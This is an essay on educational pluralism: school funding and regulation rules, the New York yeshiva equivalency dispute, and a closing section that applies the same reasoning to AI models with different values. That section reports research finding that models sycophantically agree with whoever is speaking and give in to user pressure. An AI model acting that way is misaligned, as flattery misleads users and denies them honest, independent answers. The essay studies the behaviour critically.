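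Westheimer also finds it ironic that Berner uses words such as "pluralism" and "mosaic" to defend schools that may admit only people of one faith, or exclude people for their sexual orientation. Berner's position is consistent, because she openly wants variety among schools, and a city can have that even if each school is uniform inside. But he is right that a child in such a system may meet less variety than those words suggest.

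Other parts of the review are less fair. Westheimer says that Berner gives no evidence that American public education is philosophically and pedagogically uniform. But she called it "unitary", which she defined as funded, regulated and delivered by government, and this is broadly true of district schools however they teach. He also says that she ignores a finding by David Campbell, a political scientist at Notre Dame, that pupils at non-Catholic religious schools are less politically tolerant. Her report mentions the finding, though she calls the difference slight and attributes it to Protestant schools. Westheimer also criticises her for relying on advocacy groups, but takes his own figures on the cost of Californian charter schools from In the Public Interest, which campaigns against privatisation.

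Berner's 2025 policy brief addresses some of Westheimer's points without mentioning him. She agrees that non-state schools can either widen or narrow inequality in access to a good education, depending on how the state designs the system. She wants governments to fund schools fully, with more money for poor children, and to give individual advice to parents who don't know how to choose. She acknowledges that poor transport and health care hold children back. These conditions make her case more plausible, but they also make her 80% figure less relevant, because UNESCO didn't ask whether any of the countries it counted met them.

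### From common practice to obligation

The word "norm" can mean what most people do or what they ought to do. When Berner sets out strategies to bring American schools "into the democratic norm", readers can easily slide from the first meaning to the second.

Examples from other countries are good evidence that pluralism is possible. The Netherlands shows that a state can fund Catholic, Muslim and secular schools without collapsing. Berner adds that many of the highest-scoring systems were pluralist in the 2009 and 2016 international surveys, which tested the civic knowledge of more than 100,000 eighth-graders. Such comparisons can't show that pluralism makes better citizens, for the reasons Westheimer gives about test scores, but they make it hard to believe that pluralism is incompatible with educating citizens for democracy. A few well-documented democracies are enough to support this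 point, whether the worldwide figure is 84% or 24%.

But the fact that a practice is common among democracies doesn't show that they ought to adopt it. England and Denmark, two of Berner's examples of pluralist schooling, both have official churches, as did several other European democracies for much of the twentieth century. Few American pluralists would conclude that the United States should establish a church. They would say that an official church is unfair to people of other faiths. A defender of common schools can likewise argue that dividing children by religion is wrong, even if many democracies pay for it.

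If the practice of democracies settled whether states should fund many kinds of school, public opinion in them should presumably count too. UNESCO reports that in surveys of 35 middle- and high-income countries, 89% of people said governments had the main responsibility for providing school education. Support was lowest in India (46%) and the Philippines (63%), where people have a lot of experience of non-state schools. Pluralists could answer that a government can meet this responsibility by paying others to run schools, or that a majority may be wrong about what it owes to dissenters. The second answer is strong, and it applies to a majority of countries too. If families have a right to a school they can accept in good conscience, they had it even when hardly any state would pay for one, so the right doesn't depend on how many states pay now.

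## What must publicly funded schools have in common?

Even if some families have a claim to schools they can accept in good conscience, the state must still decide which schools qualify for funding. The common requirements Berner has in mind cover teaching, curriculum and assessment, and she says governments often add rules on admissions and hiring. Such rules assure the public that it is paying for a real education, but some also limit how Catholic, Muslim or Montessori a school can be.

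### Six kinds of requirement

*Freedom and Accountability*, by Glenn and De Groof, compares the rules for non-state schools in about two dozen countries around 2002. Some of these rules have probably changed since. Most of the governments set the subjects and hours, inspected schools, and held high-stakes examinations at the end of secondary school. The table gives a lighter and a heavier version of each kind of requirement.

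| Requirement | A lighter rule | A heavier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Belgium: the government set goals, and schools chose how to reach them | Luxembourg: denominational schools taught the same syllabus as public schools |
| Examinations | Most countries: school-leaving examinations, but no ranking of schools by test scores | England: the government also used test scores to rank or rate schools |
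| Inspection | Denmark: parents could choose the person who supervised their school | Netherlands: the central government was responsible for inspection |
| Teachers | Denmark: schools chose staff to suit their own aims | Netherlands: teachers had to meet the standards for public schools |
| Admissions | Netherlands: each school's board decided whom to admit | Sweden: schools had to take every applicant they had room for |
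| Civic content | Spain: teaching had to respect human and civil rights | New Zealand: schools had to instil "patriotism and loyalty" |

A country can be strict about one of these things and relaxed about another. The Netherlands controlled who could teach but let schools select their pupils. Denmark was the only country in the study that did not control the standard of teachers and teaching, and its national officials checked little except the accounts. Berner counts Denmark as a pluralist system, so the common academic standards in her definition are stronger than those in some of the countries she cites.

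### Which requirements limit a school's outlook?

Examinations probably interfere least, because they test what pupils know rather than what they believe. A Dutch creationist school whose pupils must show that they understand evolution can still choose its own books, open the day with prayer, and tell the class that the theory is false.

A list of required subjects mostly takes time away from a school's other subjects. A Jewish school that must teach five hours of mathematics a week has five fewer hours for Talmud, but it can teach fractions without denying anything in the Talmud. Comparative religion and ethics are more sensitive subjects, and according to Berner, many OECD countries require them in every school year, even at religious schools. A Catholic school may be glad to teach about Buddhism and still object, as Loyola did in Quebec, if the state also dictates the standpoint from which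 it must teach.

The effect of inspection depends on what inspectors may look at. In Portugal, inspectors could inspect non-state schools but not the ideological, philosophical or religious basis of the teaching. An inspector judging whether a school is open-minded needs a view of what open-mindedness is, and the school may not share it.

A state can require teachers to be qualified and still let a school prefer those who share its faith. In the Netherlands, teachers at a Catholic school needed the same qualifications as public school teachers but also had to work loyally for the school's goals. A French law of 1977 requires teachers at schools under contract with the state to respect the school's distinctive character. Glenn and De Groof think religious schools would struggle to keep their mission without some freedom of this kind. This freedom puts teachers of other beliefs at a disadvantage,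 because a school may refuse to hire them for publicly funded jobs.

Admissions rules affect a school's character by influencing who attends, even though they don't directly govern lessons. Under a sensible compromise in Spain, funded schools could not select pupils by religion, but parents who chose a religious school accepted its religious instruction. This would answer part of Westheimer's complaint that funded schools may admit only people of one faith, because any family willing to accept the school's teaching could apply.

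Civic requirements go furthest, since they concern what pupils should value. Glenn and De Groof distinguish the rules of civic life from personal preferences. They think a state may require schools to teach respect for women's rights at work and as citizens, but doubt that it may stop a conservative school from teaching that women find their greatest fulfilment as mothers. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, though a girl who is taught this throughout her schooling may never make much use of those rights.

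### The Hasidic schools of New York

In New York, even a short list of required basic subjects has led to a decade of conflict. Some Hasidic yeshivas (Jewish religious schools) limit secular lessons to give pupils more time for sacred texts. These schools receive some public money and services, but New York does not fund them the way the Netherlands funds its religious schools. The dispute is mainly about whether the state should permit such schooling, because parents can meet their legal duty to educate their children only through schooling that satisfies the state's standard.

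For more than 130 years, New York has required teaching outside the public schools to be "at least substantially equivalent" to teaching in the local public schools (Barclay and Schwartzott, 2025, *Substantial Equivalency Law for Nonpublic Schools Amended*). For most of that time nobody defined the phrase, and officials rarely found that a school fell short. A 2018 amendment, designed with yeshivas in mind, gave the state rather than the local district the final decision about those schools. In 2022, the New York State Education Department (NYSED) defined equivalence as a program "comparable to that offered in public schools" that helps pupils progress from grade to grade. According to NYSED's *Substantial Equivalency*, the standard is based on teaching English, mathematics, science and social studies.

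In 2023, after an eight-year investigation, officials found that 18 of 27 Hasidic schools did not teach these subjects well enough, according to JNS's *NYC must say publicly how it decides if yeshivahs are complying*. This is not true of yeshivas in general. The Jewish Press (2026) reports that several in Brooklyn averaged in the high 80s and 90s on the state's English examination, compared with a public school average of 58.4. The newspaper accepts that these schools do not represent every yeshiva, and such figures exclude schools whose pupils never take the examination.

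If a school failed under the 2022 rules, the New York Appellate Division explained, the state would no longer count it as providing compulsory education, parents would have to enrol their children elsewhere, and public services to the school and its pupils would stop. In May 2025, New York City wrote to parents at six schools that this would happen on 30 June, according to Agudath Israel's *NY Court, Citing New Legislation, Stays Yeshiva Shutdowns*. Agudath Israel, an Orthodox advocacy group, had by then helped persuade the legislature to change the law.

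### The 2025 rollback

The legislature made the change in the state budget that Governor Kathy Hochul approved on 9 May 2025. Barclay and Schwartzott list several new ways for a school to prove equivalence. Two of them use yearly tests in much the same subjects and grades as the state's tests. A school can show that its pupils score "proficient" at as high a rate as similar pupils in the area or the state. Or it can show that its pupils take the tests at least as often as the state average over three years, and that it uses the results to improve its teaching.

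Suppose 90% of pupils statewide take the tests, and a yeshiva with 100 pupils tests 92 of them, of whom five score as proficient. The school could still qualify on participation despite failing badly on proficiency. Berner wants states to hold schools accountable for academic results, but this rule requires hardly any.

The budget deal also gave schools until 2033 to comply, according to *Budget deal would delay private school education standards* (2025). A child who started first grade in 2025 will have finished eighth grade by then. NYSED's *Further Interim directions to Local School Authorities (LSA) and nonpublic schools* (2025) tells local officials that a school choosing one of the new test routes counts as equivalent during this period. "All that is presently required" is for the school to opt in, and officials should disregard any plan it had agreed to for fixing its teaching.

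The department's spokesman called the change a "retreat from educational responsibility", according to NY State of Politics' *N.Y. lawmakers defend nonpublic school rule changes in budget* (2025). Kalman Yeger, an assemblyman who voted for it, said that if the state was going to put its foot on the neck of schools "that do incredible work", it should at least do it right.

The courts weakened enforcement further. In June 2025, New York's highest court upheld the 2022 rules but found that they do not "authorize school closures" or require parents to withdraw their children. Yeshiva World News' *LEGAL SHOWDOWN* quotes the judges as leaving parents to work out how to obey the law. Both sides claimed a partial victory, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court Strikes Balance on Secular Standards, Religious Schools*. Later that year, a trial judge ruled that the department had acted "contrary to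 law" in deciding that the six failing schools were no longer schools, as JNS's *NY Supreme Court rules against state, says Brooklyn yeshivahs can stay open* reports. Those schools could also use the new routes, which for the time being let a school satisfy the state's standard by filling in a form.

In September 2025, four current and former pupils sued on behalf of an estimated 100,000 Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox students, according to Brooklyn Paper. They argue that the rollback denies them the basic education that the state constitution promises. In April 2026, Justice Katherine Levine said she feared that applying this promise to private schools would let the department "go in and do whatever it wants" (Bloomberg Law, *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Could ‘Open Flood Gates,’ Judge Says*, 2026). Five days later, she doubted that yeshiva pupils had a constitutional right to that education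 and suggested that the case might depend on whether the state had denied them due process (Bloomberg Law, *NY Yeshiva Regulation Row Hinges on Students’ Due Process Rights*, 2026).

Her fear is reasonable if "basic education" can mean whatever officials want, but a court could recognise a right to be taught four subjects without letting anyone change what a Talmud class teaches. The pupils also have a stronger claim than the state, because they are asking for something they need themselves. If a young man leaves school unable to get by in English or do arithmetic, he can't take part effectively in life outside his community, and so lacks the real right to leave that even Galston requires.

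### Would Belgium's arrangement work in New York?

In her interview with Hess, Berner recommended Belgium as a model for New York. She said Hasidic schools there teach secular subjects in the morning, some starting as early as 6 a.m., and sacred studies in the afternoon. She did not name the schools, say whether they take public money, or report how much their pupils learn, so her account is weak evidence for a policy.

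A longer day would help a school that is willing to teach mathematics but short of time, though not one that objects to secular learning itself. BK Reader's *NY Court Temporarily Pauses Judgement on 3 Brooklyn Yeshivas* reports that, according to NYSED's spokesman, the yeshivas that sued had "expressed no intention" of offering a basic education in the four subjects. He was speaking for one side of a lawsuit, but if he is right, changing the timetable will not settle the dispute.

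Glenn and De Groof list Belgium among the countries that in principle fund non-state schools as fully as public ones. A Belgian official can therefore offer to pay a school's running costs in return for a morning of secular lessons, while a New York official can mostly only threaten to stop recognising the school. This incentive is a good argument for pluralism if the school wants the money enough to accept the lessons.

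### How much should the state require?

Glenn and De Groof call public funding an "ambiguous embrace", because it can stop schools from being different and so deprive parents of a real choice. Elsewhere Glenn argues that alternatives to government schools matter only if nobody has "compelled – or seduced" them into copying those schools. He also points out that the human rights covenant pluralists cite protects a choice of schools that meet the state's minimum standards, and a government could set standards that make a distinctive school impossible.

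California is an example of compulsion. Under federal law, the public pays for some disabled children to attend certified private schools when public schools cannot meet their needs. California refused to certify religious schools until a federal appeals court found the exclusion unconstitutional in 2024. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 would certify them if they swear that their services are "secular, neutral and respectful regarding religion". These schools may not give religious instruction to children placed by public agencies, even if the parents ask for it.

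*Orthodox Jews sue California over special education funding restrictions* (JNS, 2026) describes a suit by two Orthodox families. In their complaint, the families explain that Modern Orthodox Jews treat secular study as part of understanding the Torah, and the Torah as part of understanding the world. Their objection also poses a difficulty for Berner, whose argument relies on separating a school's ethos from its curriculum. But she would let a school teach religion alongside the required subjects, whereas California would forbid it for these children. That restriction does not improve the teaching of mathematics, and it removes the parents' reason for choosing the school.

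American courts may be pushing states away from conditions like this one. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled that Oklahoma could not exclude a proposed Jewish charter school from its program while the school's lawsuit continued, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Jewish Charter school secures win in federal court* (2026). He held that the state's nonsectarian rule discriminates against schools "solely because of their religious character". A lawyer for the state's charter school board, which sided with the school, expected the losing side to appeal. Opponents said the school would indoctrinate pupils and discriminate against families of other beliefs. If such rulings stand, states will have to rely more on requirements for results and admissions, such as the lotteries that charter schools must hold when they have more applicants than places.

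Seduction is harder to see, because a school agrees to each step. It may hire conventionally trained teachers and drop an unusual subject to make time for tested ones, until it resembles a nearby public school. Glenn and De Groof admit that professional norms and parents who don't share the founders' vision can have the same effect as government. They think belonging to a network of similar schools helps a school resist.

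Glenn and De Groof would still give public money only to schools that provide "public education that meets public standards", whoever runs them. Berner would agree. The main difference is that Glenn and De Groof fear schools will lose their character, while Berner fears pupils will learn too little.

One way to reduce the conflict is to let schools choose between contracts, as France does. Schools under one kind of contract teach the same curriculum as public schools and may charge families only for specific things, such as religious instruction and sports equipment. Schools under a looser contract need only refer to the public curriculum. The state pays their teachers, and they may charge fees for other costs. A school can choose more freedom and less state funding, but only families who can afford the fees benefit from that choice.

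If a government has to choose one instrument, examinations are the best candidate. DeJong VanHof cites international comparisons in which school systems with national exit exams had higher achievement, though such comparisons can't show that the exams were the cause. Our Town Downtown's *Seven Changes Shaping City Public Schools in the New Academic Year* (2026) says, however, that research suggests exit exams do little to promote learning. Pluralists can accept either finding, because they need examinations to reveal whether a school has taught its pupils anything, and a test can do that even if it doesn't make them learn more.

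### Public money without academic conditions

Many recent American programs require much less than Berner wants. Education savings accounts usually give parents 85 to 95% of what the state would have spent on their child, according to the Washington Examiner's *What makes a school 'public'?*. Berner said she would be pessimistic about these accounts' long-term success if they "jettison all public assurance of quality".

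Savings accounts are also harder to oversee than schools. Parents may use one to combine a tutor, an online course and a music teacher, which leaves the state with no school to inspect and no admissions policy to regulate. The state can still test the child, as Mill proposed. Requiring this test and publishing the results would address much of Berner's objection while leaving families free to decide how to teach.

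The federal government is about to add a large program of its own, the Education Freedom Tax Credit. From 1 January 2027, it will reduce a taxpayer's federal tax by the full amount she donates to organisations that give scholarships, up to $1,700, or $3,400 for a married couple. The Treasury will therefore bear the whole cost of donations up to those limits. Pupils at public or private schools can use the scholarships for expenses such as tuition, transport and tutoring, according to Jewish Insider's *Kathy Hochul embraces tax initiative to help fund Jewish education* (2026).

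Families with incomes of up to 300% of their area's median can qualify, and children already in private school are eligible. Pupils benefit only if their state opts in. JNS's *NY will join federal school-choice tax-credit program, Hochul says* reports that 30 states had done so when New York announced it would join. The Orthodox Union, which campaigned for the credit, said the program could direct more than $1.5 billion a year towards education in New York. That would take the equivalent of about 880,000 people each giving $1,700.

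The conditions in these reports concern donors, incomes, expenses and state participation, and none sets an academic standard. As described, the tax credit fits the market model of schooling, not pluralism. Some critics say there is too little oversight to prevent fraud, but an honest scholarship organisation could still pay for a school that teaches very little.

State law may add requirements that the federal program lacks, as Indiana's testing rules could. In New York, though, a yeshiva that has only opted in to the new test routes counts as equivalent for now, so its pupils could apparently use scholarships before anyone has checked what they learn. Hochul said she would join only if public school pupils could benefit too. That condition concerns who gets the money, and a pluralist governor would also have set conditions on what schools do with it.

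### Who writes the common requirements?

The disagreements that led a country to fund different schools can return when someone has to decide what those schools must have in common. In Hawkins County, for example, some parents objected on religious grounds to the reading books that the schools required.

Some schools distrusted the officials who wrote New York's 2022 rules. The Jewish Press reports that in 2019, while the state was proposing detailed requirements, it could not provide some records explaining how it had developed them. In January 2020, the newspaper also asked New York City for documents on how it interpreted the law when it judged yeshivas. The city refused to release some of them, and an appellate court did not rule against the city until 12 November 2026. Schools had good reason to complain, because they could not easily meet a standard, or argue against it, without knowing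 how inspectors understood it.

Legislators wrote the 2025 changes. NYSED said in its *Statement regarding 2025 budget amendments to the Compulsory Education Law* (2025) that it had been shut out of the negotiations and could not tell what the provision was for, since budget items come with no statement of purpose. Elected politicians have a better claim than officials to settle contested questions of value, but they also answer to organised groups. Parents who want less secular teaching can organise more easily than the children who will need that teaching.

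Schools can also help to write the rules. Glenn and De Groof say that the Australian and Dutch governments negotiate with networks of schools, and DeJong VanHof describes a federation of independent schools that plays a similar role in British Columbia. New York's 2025 law lets a school qualify through an accrediting agency approved by the state's education commissioner. People who run religious schools can often tell which requirements would damage their schools, while officials may not notice. But they should not make the final decision, because they would then be setting the standards for their own schools.

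Another weakness of New York's standard is that it changes whenever the public schools do. After the class of 2027, the state plans to stop requiring pupils to pass its examinations to graduate. Officials propose six qualities instead, including critical thinking and being a "global citizen". The Board of Regents, which governs education in the state, had not yet approved the change at the start of the school year. If private schools later had to be equivalent in this respect too, a Hasidic school could agree to teach algebra and still object that the state was telling it what kind of person to produce.

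A pluralist state can reduce these conflicts by keeping its requirements few, stating them as things pupils should know or be able to do, and publishing how it applies them. It can also let a school replace a disputed course with its own if the pupils learn the same material, as Loyola wanted to do in Quebec. It cannot avoid every disagreement, because someone still has to decide that evolution belongs on the science exam and that an hour of Talmud does not count as English. A family that rejects those decisions will correctly say that the state has taken a side on them.

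## Does the same reasoning require tolerance of AI models with different values?

For AI models, the question is whether a state should let a company, church or charity offer a model with its own moral and political outlook, and let people use it. New York can require a yeshiva to teach English without telling it what to believe about the Talmud. Governments that regulate AI models also have to separate what every model must do from the outlook it may express, even if they don't fund any. Galston and Ebels-Duggan wrote about people and schools, and AI researchers who write about pluralism seldom mention schools, so applying the school arguments to models means extending them.

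### How a model comes to have values

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of human writing and picks up many of the assumptions in that writing. Its developer then trains it to behave in particular ways. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, issued in January 2026, is about eighty pages long.

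A company can also give system instructions to a finished model, which receives them along with the user's messages. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic has used these instructions to steer its models away from subjective political questions. Instructions are easier to change than training but less reliable.

These steps give a model its values, meaning the moral and political dispositions it shows in what it says, recommends and refuses. This description doesn't assume that the model is conscious. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an artificial agent has no inherent values, because people program its objectives. People cannot specify those objectives completely, so a model may still behave in ways nobody intended.

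### Whose liberty is at stake?

If LaCroix is right, Galston's presumption protects the people who make or use a model, not the model itself. Galston's premise about value still applies. If no single ranking of goods is valid for everyone, a government cannot make every model recommend the same way of life on the ground that it is the best. His premise about authority covers only some of the groups that build models. If a Catholic diocese trained an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to answer according to Church teaching, it would be doing something much like founding a Catholic school, and the case for permitting it would be nearly as strong as in *Pierce*. A company that sells a general assistant to people of every faith has a weaker claim because its customers, unlike the members of a church, have not joined it to live by its convictions.

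An adult who chooses a model for herself has the strongest claim to tolerance. A Hindu widow who wants advice that takes her tradition seriously is leading her own life, so Green's complaint that Galston lets some people lead other people's lives does not apply to her. The law requires children to attend school but does not require her to use a model, which weakens any claim that the state must supply one she can accept. But her claim to be left alone doesn't depend on compulsion, just as closing a temple would restrict its worshippers even though nobody has to attend.

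Parents are a harder case. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a parent buying a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity to set the values of a child's AI tutor. Green's complaint and Galston's conditions for a real right to leave both apply fully to this purchase. A tutor that never mentioned other ways of life would fail Galston's requirement that members know about alternatives. It could also keep those alternatives from a child more thoroughly than a strict school, where a classmate or careless teacher may mention them. A tutor is easier to inspect, though, because an inspector can ask it a thousand questions but sees only a few of a school's lessons. A state could reasonably set requirements for children's packages that it should not set for the widow's.

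LaCroix also considers people affected by a model they did not choose. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. Expressive liberty gives a police force no right to use a model with contested values on those communities. Galston's argument is therefore a much stronger defense of models that advise willing users than of models that make decisions about other people.

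### Can one model be neutral?

People would have less need of different models if one model could be fair to every outlook. Fisher and colleagues think none can. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why a model cannot achieve it:

- The ideal of neutrality already affirms contested values, such as tolerance and civility.
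- The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position.
- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
- Training data and raters have biases, and a model whose answers are balanced on average may still give a biased one on a particular occasion.

The third reason is close to Wolterstorff's point that a school teaches something by its silence. The second is weaker because it refutes only the view that neutrality means moderation. A model can explain two parties' tax plans accurately without recommending a compromise between them.

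Ebels-Duggan's deeper objection to neutral schools is that they take a side on which questions are matters of preference. A model that tells a young man considering the army to follow his own priorities takes a side against pacifists, as the teacher does in her careers lesson. Her argument is weaker for adults than for small children, but people often ask models what to do, and describing other people's views does not answer that. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang et al., 2026) cites research finding that ChatGPT had a mixture of cultural values that matched no real population, and warns that such a mixture can favour individual autonomy when a career conflicts with family duty. A user who thinks family duty is binding would not find that advice neutral, for the same reason that a pacifist would not find the careers lesson neutral.

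*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) connects the two debates by setting Fisher and colleagues' work beside Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. It uses schools to illustrate why neutrality of effect is impossible, since education inevitably makes the social climate friendlier to some views. The distinction is useful because a developer can aim not to promote any party or religion, even though its model will probably leave some with more followers than others. Ebels-Duggan does not ask for neutrality of effect from schools, and it would be unreasonable to ask for it from models.

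Her standard of public justification also applies to state power, not to private companies, so a company doesn't owe every citizen a model that fits their convictions. But a government that licensed only "neutral" models would owe citizens a justification, and it would have to acknowledge that its definition of neutrality takes a side.

Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it.

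| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not learn what their rights are |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Stating the current school budget may look like endorsing it |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
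| One answer | Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer may still sway people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot tailor its advice |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's bias | It may entrench that bias |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Disclosure does not remove them |
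| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases coexist | Some may be unsafe or spread falsehoods |

The last technique closely resembles Ebels-Duggan's proposal. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she describes parental choice as "taking neutrality to a higher level", because the state is neutral among schools that are not neutral themselves. Fisher and colleagues look for neutrality across the whole market of models for much the same reason. They add that such a market did not yet exist, since most models leaned liberal. They also say it would work only if users knew how each model leaned.

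Their formal definition of it is less convincing. It requires the variance of models' answers to a question to exceed some threshold. Suppose researchers score answers from −1 for the far left to 1 for the far right. Four models at −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a variance of 1, while four spaced evenly from −1 to 1 have a variance of about 0.56. A polarised market therefore scores higher than one that also serves people in between. The measure also can't show whether anybody serves the Hindu widow, whose outlook may not fit on that scale.

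### One model for every outlook

The main alternative to having many models with different values is a single model that accommodates those differences. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to build such a model, and later papers have mostly adopted their terms. An Overton pluralist model presents the range of reasonable views on a disputed question, a steerable pluralist model adopts a particular outlook on request, and a distributional pluralist model gives answers that match the spread of opinion in a population.

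Suppose 10% of a country's adults are pacifists, and people ask AI models whether soldiering is wrong. An Overton model explains the pacifist view and its rivals to everyone. A steerable model answers as a pacifist if the user wants a pacifist's advice. A distributional model gives the pacifist answer about one time in ten. That may be useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it does little for a pacifist, who would hear her own view only occasionally.

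An Overton model is like a school that presents many worldviews neutrally, and it has the same problems. A steerable model is more interesting because it can teach Catholics from a Catholic outlook and Muslims from a Muslim one, which no single school can do. If steering worked well, adults could get advice from within their own outlook without anyone building a separate model for them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows mixed results for these approaches. Fisher and colleagues tested how four models, all since superseded, handled different kinds of political question. They wrote 150 political opinion questions in 20 formats each, for a total of 3,000 prompts, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. Two people checked a sample of 15 answers from each set of questions, and agreement was 75%. GPT-4o presented a range of views in 99.3% of its answers to the opinion questions. The Chinese model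 R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in about 8%.

A model can also present too many sides. The researchers turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on about 69% of them and avoided another 17%. A teacher who treated racial equality as one reasonable opinion among several would make the same mistake. The 99.3% score therefore shows that a model can list opinions, but not that it can tell which questions have more than one reasonable answer.

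Models did much worse when the disagreement was harder to spot. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 synthetic prompts containing a conflict between objectives, a disagreement between legitimate groups, or an ambiguity that called for more information. Four models gave 364 answers, and only 13.7% handled the problem well, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Some answers looked sensible but merged the positions of people who disagreed. The researchers call the test a demonstration rather than a benchmark, and its score covers missing information as well as conflicts of value, so the test doesn't measure how often models misrepresent moral disagreement. It does suggest that models handle disagreement worse in ordinary use than on openly political questions.

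Steering has a different weakness. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that training on human approval teaches models to agree with whoever is speaking. Suppose one user defends conscription, another condemns it, and the model agrees with both. Its answers together match the range of opinion, but neither user has encountered the other's view. The paper proposes a score to distinguish a model that changes its position for a good reason from one that gives in to pressure. In a small test, with samples of 198 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o, both models tended to follow the user's opinion and did poorly at revising their own for good reasons. The paper acknowledges that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that this choice is also contested.

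Agreeing with a Catholic is different from giving him Catholic advice. A good teacher at a Catholic school tells a pupil when he has misunderstood Church teaching or is making excuses for himself. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish imposing goals on people from "consented guidance", in which users ask a system to help them live up to goals they have chosen. A steerable model that only flatters its users doesn't give them this help. But the training that makes it flatter them would have the same effect on a separate Catholic model, so flattery is not a reason to prefer many models.

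Adopting a user's outlook may also make it harder for him to change it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people with personal assistants. If V is the user's current value and M is the assistant's record of it, the basic equations are:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

change in V due to the assistant = α(M(t) − V(t))

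Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly it influences the user. Suppose a user's value has moved from 0 to 1 but the record is still 0. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and no other influences, the next step raises the record to 0.1 and lowers the user's value to 0.8. The assistant moves the user back towards his old value faster than its record catches up with his new one. The researchers also describe "trust traps", in which people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them even after both have lost touch with the world around them.

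These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing users. They also depend on the assumption that people do better when their values fit their surroundings, which a religious dissenter need not accept. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would trouble Galston if it made people less able to assess other ways of life.

Studies also suggest that steering and matching have technical limits. Laukkonen and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that developers could steer models towards a group's opinions only to a limited extent. Sorensen's team found that standard training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. A compromise called Modular Pluralism connects a general model to small models trained for particular communities, so developers can add a new community without retraining the whole system.

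Even if a model were perfectly steerable, one company would still decide which outlooks users can choose. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people about how its models should behave and revised its published rules in some places where respondents disagreed with them. It rejected other proposals, including customised political content, because of the risks. A setting that a company may remove is more like an exemption from lessons in a common school than like a separate school. Steering makes it reasonable not to expect a different model for every creed, but it does little to justify a state ban on building one.

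### How firm should the common requirements be?

Laukkonen and colleagues make the broadest case for letting people build AI models with different values. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, but they don't write on behalf of their employers. They argue that knowledge of what makes a life go well is widely dispersed, so a central attempt to define it must end in paternalism or authoritarianism. They object that a handful of scientists now make most of the moral choices built into leading models. They would separate a model's abilities from the values added to it, so that charities, professional bodies and communities could offer competing sets of values. Users could switch between these sets, and auditors would check whether a product upheld the values it claimed. Pluralists can cite common practice when they argue for diverse schools, but that argument has little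 support here because few such institutions have operated at scale.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, fear that pluralism will give harmful beliefs a new way to spread. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of survey respondents said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan want every model to aim for competence within firm limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model may draft a persuasive sales pitch, for example, but not invent a customer's testimonial. Within these limits, they want models to adapt to local customs and to real disagreements about values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

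The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Laukkonen and colleagues also want models to stay safe and cooperative, and Kazeev and Phan say their floor permits far more than it rules out. Both positions resemble educational pluralism, though neither paper makes that comparison.

Kazeev and Phan expect critics to call their floor a product of Western culture. They reply that each requirement is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged by the facts, competence by results, honesty by the model's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. This reply works well for accuracy about vaccines or election dates, but less well for two kinds of case that matter to religious families.

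First, the floor allows some things that Kazeev and Phan dislike. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where smacking children at home is legal. A model there could report the evidence of harm accurately, obey the law, and still say that parents have the authority to smack. Kazeev and Phan could call this incompetent advice for a parent whose goal is a healthy child, but they judge competence by the user's goal, and some parents put obedience first. To rule this advice out, they need a premise about children's rights as well as one about facts.

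Second, the floor may exclude too much. They define honesty partly as not saying things that the model's own probabilities indicate are false. A model trained mostly on general text might assign a low probability to the resurrection, and it could then say that Christians believe in the resurrection but not that it happened. Ebels-Duggan's preferred school teaches its worldview as true, so a tutor that could only describe that worldview would not provide the same kind of education. Their accuracy rule would also be stricter on evolution than the Dutch rule for creationist schools. A fairer rule would require a religious model to state the scientific evidence correctly and to make clear when it is speaking from faith.

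### Limits on danger and limits on outlook

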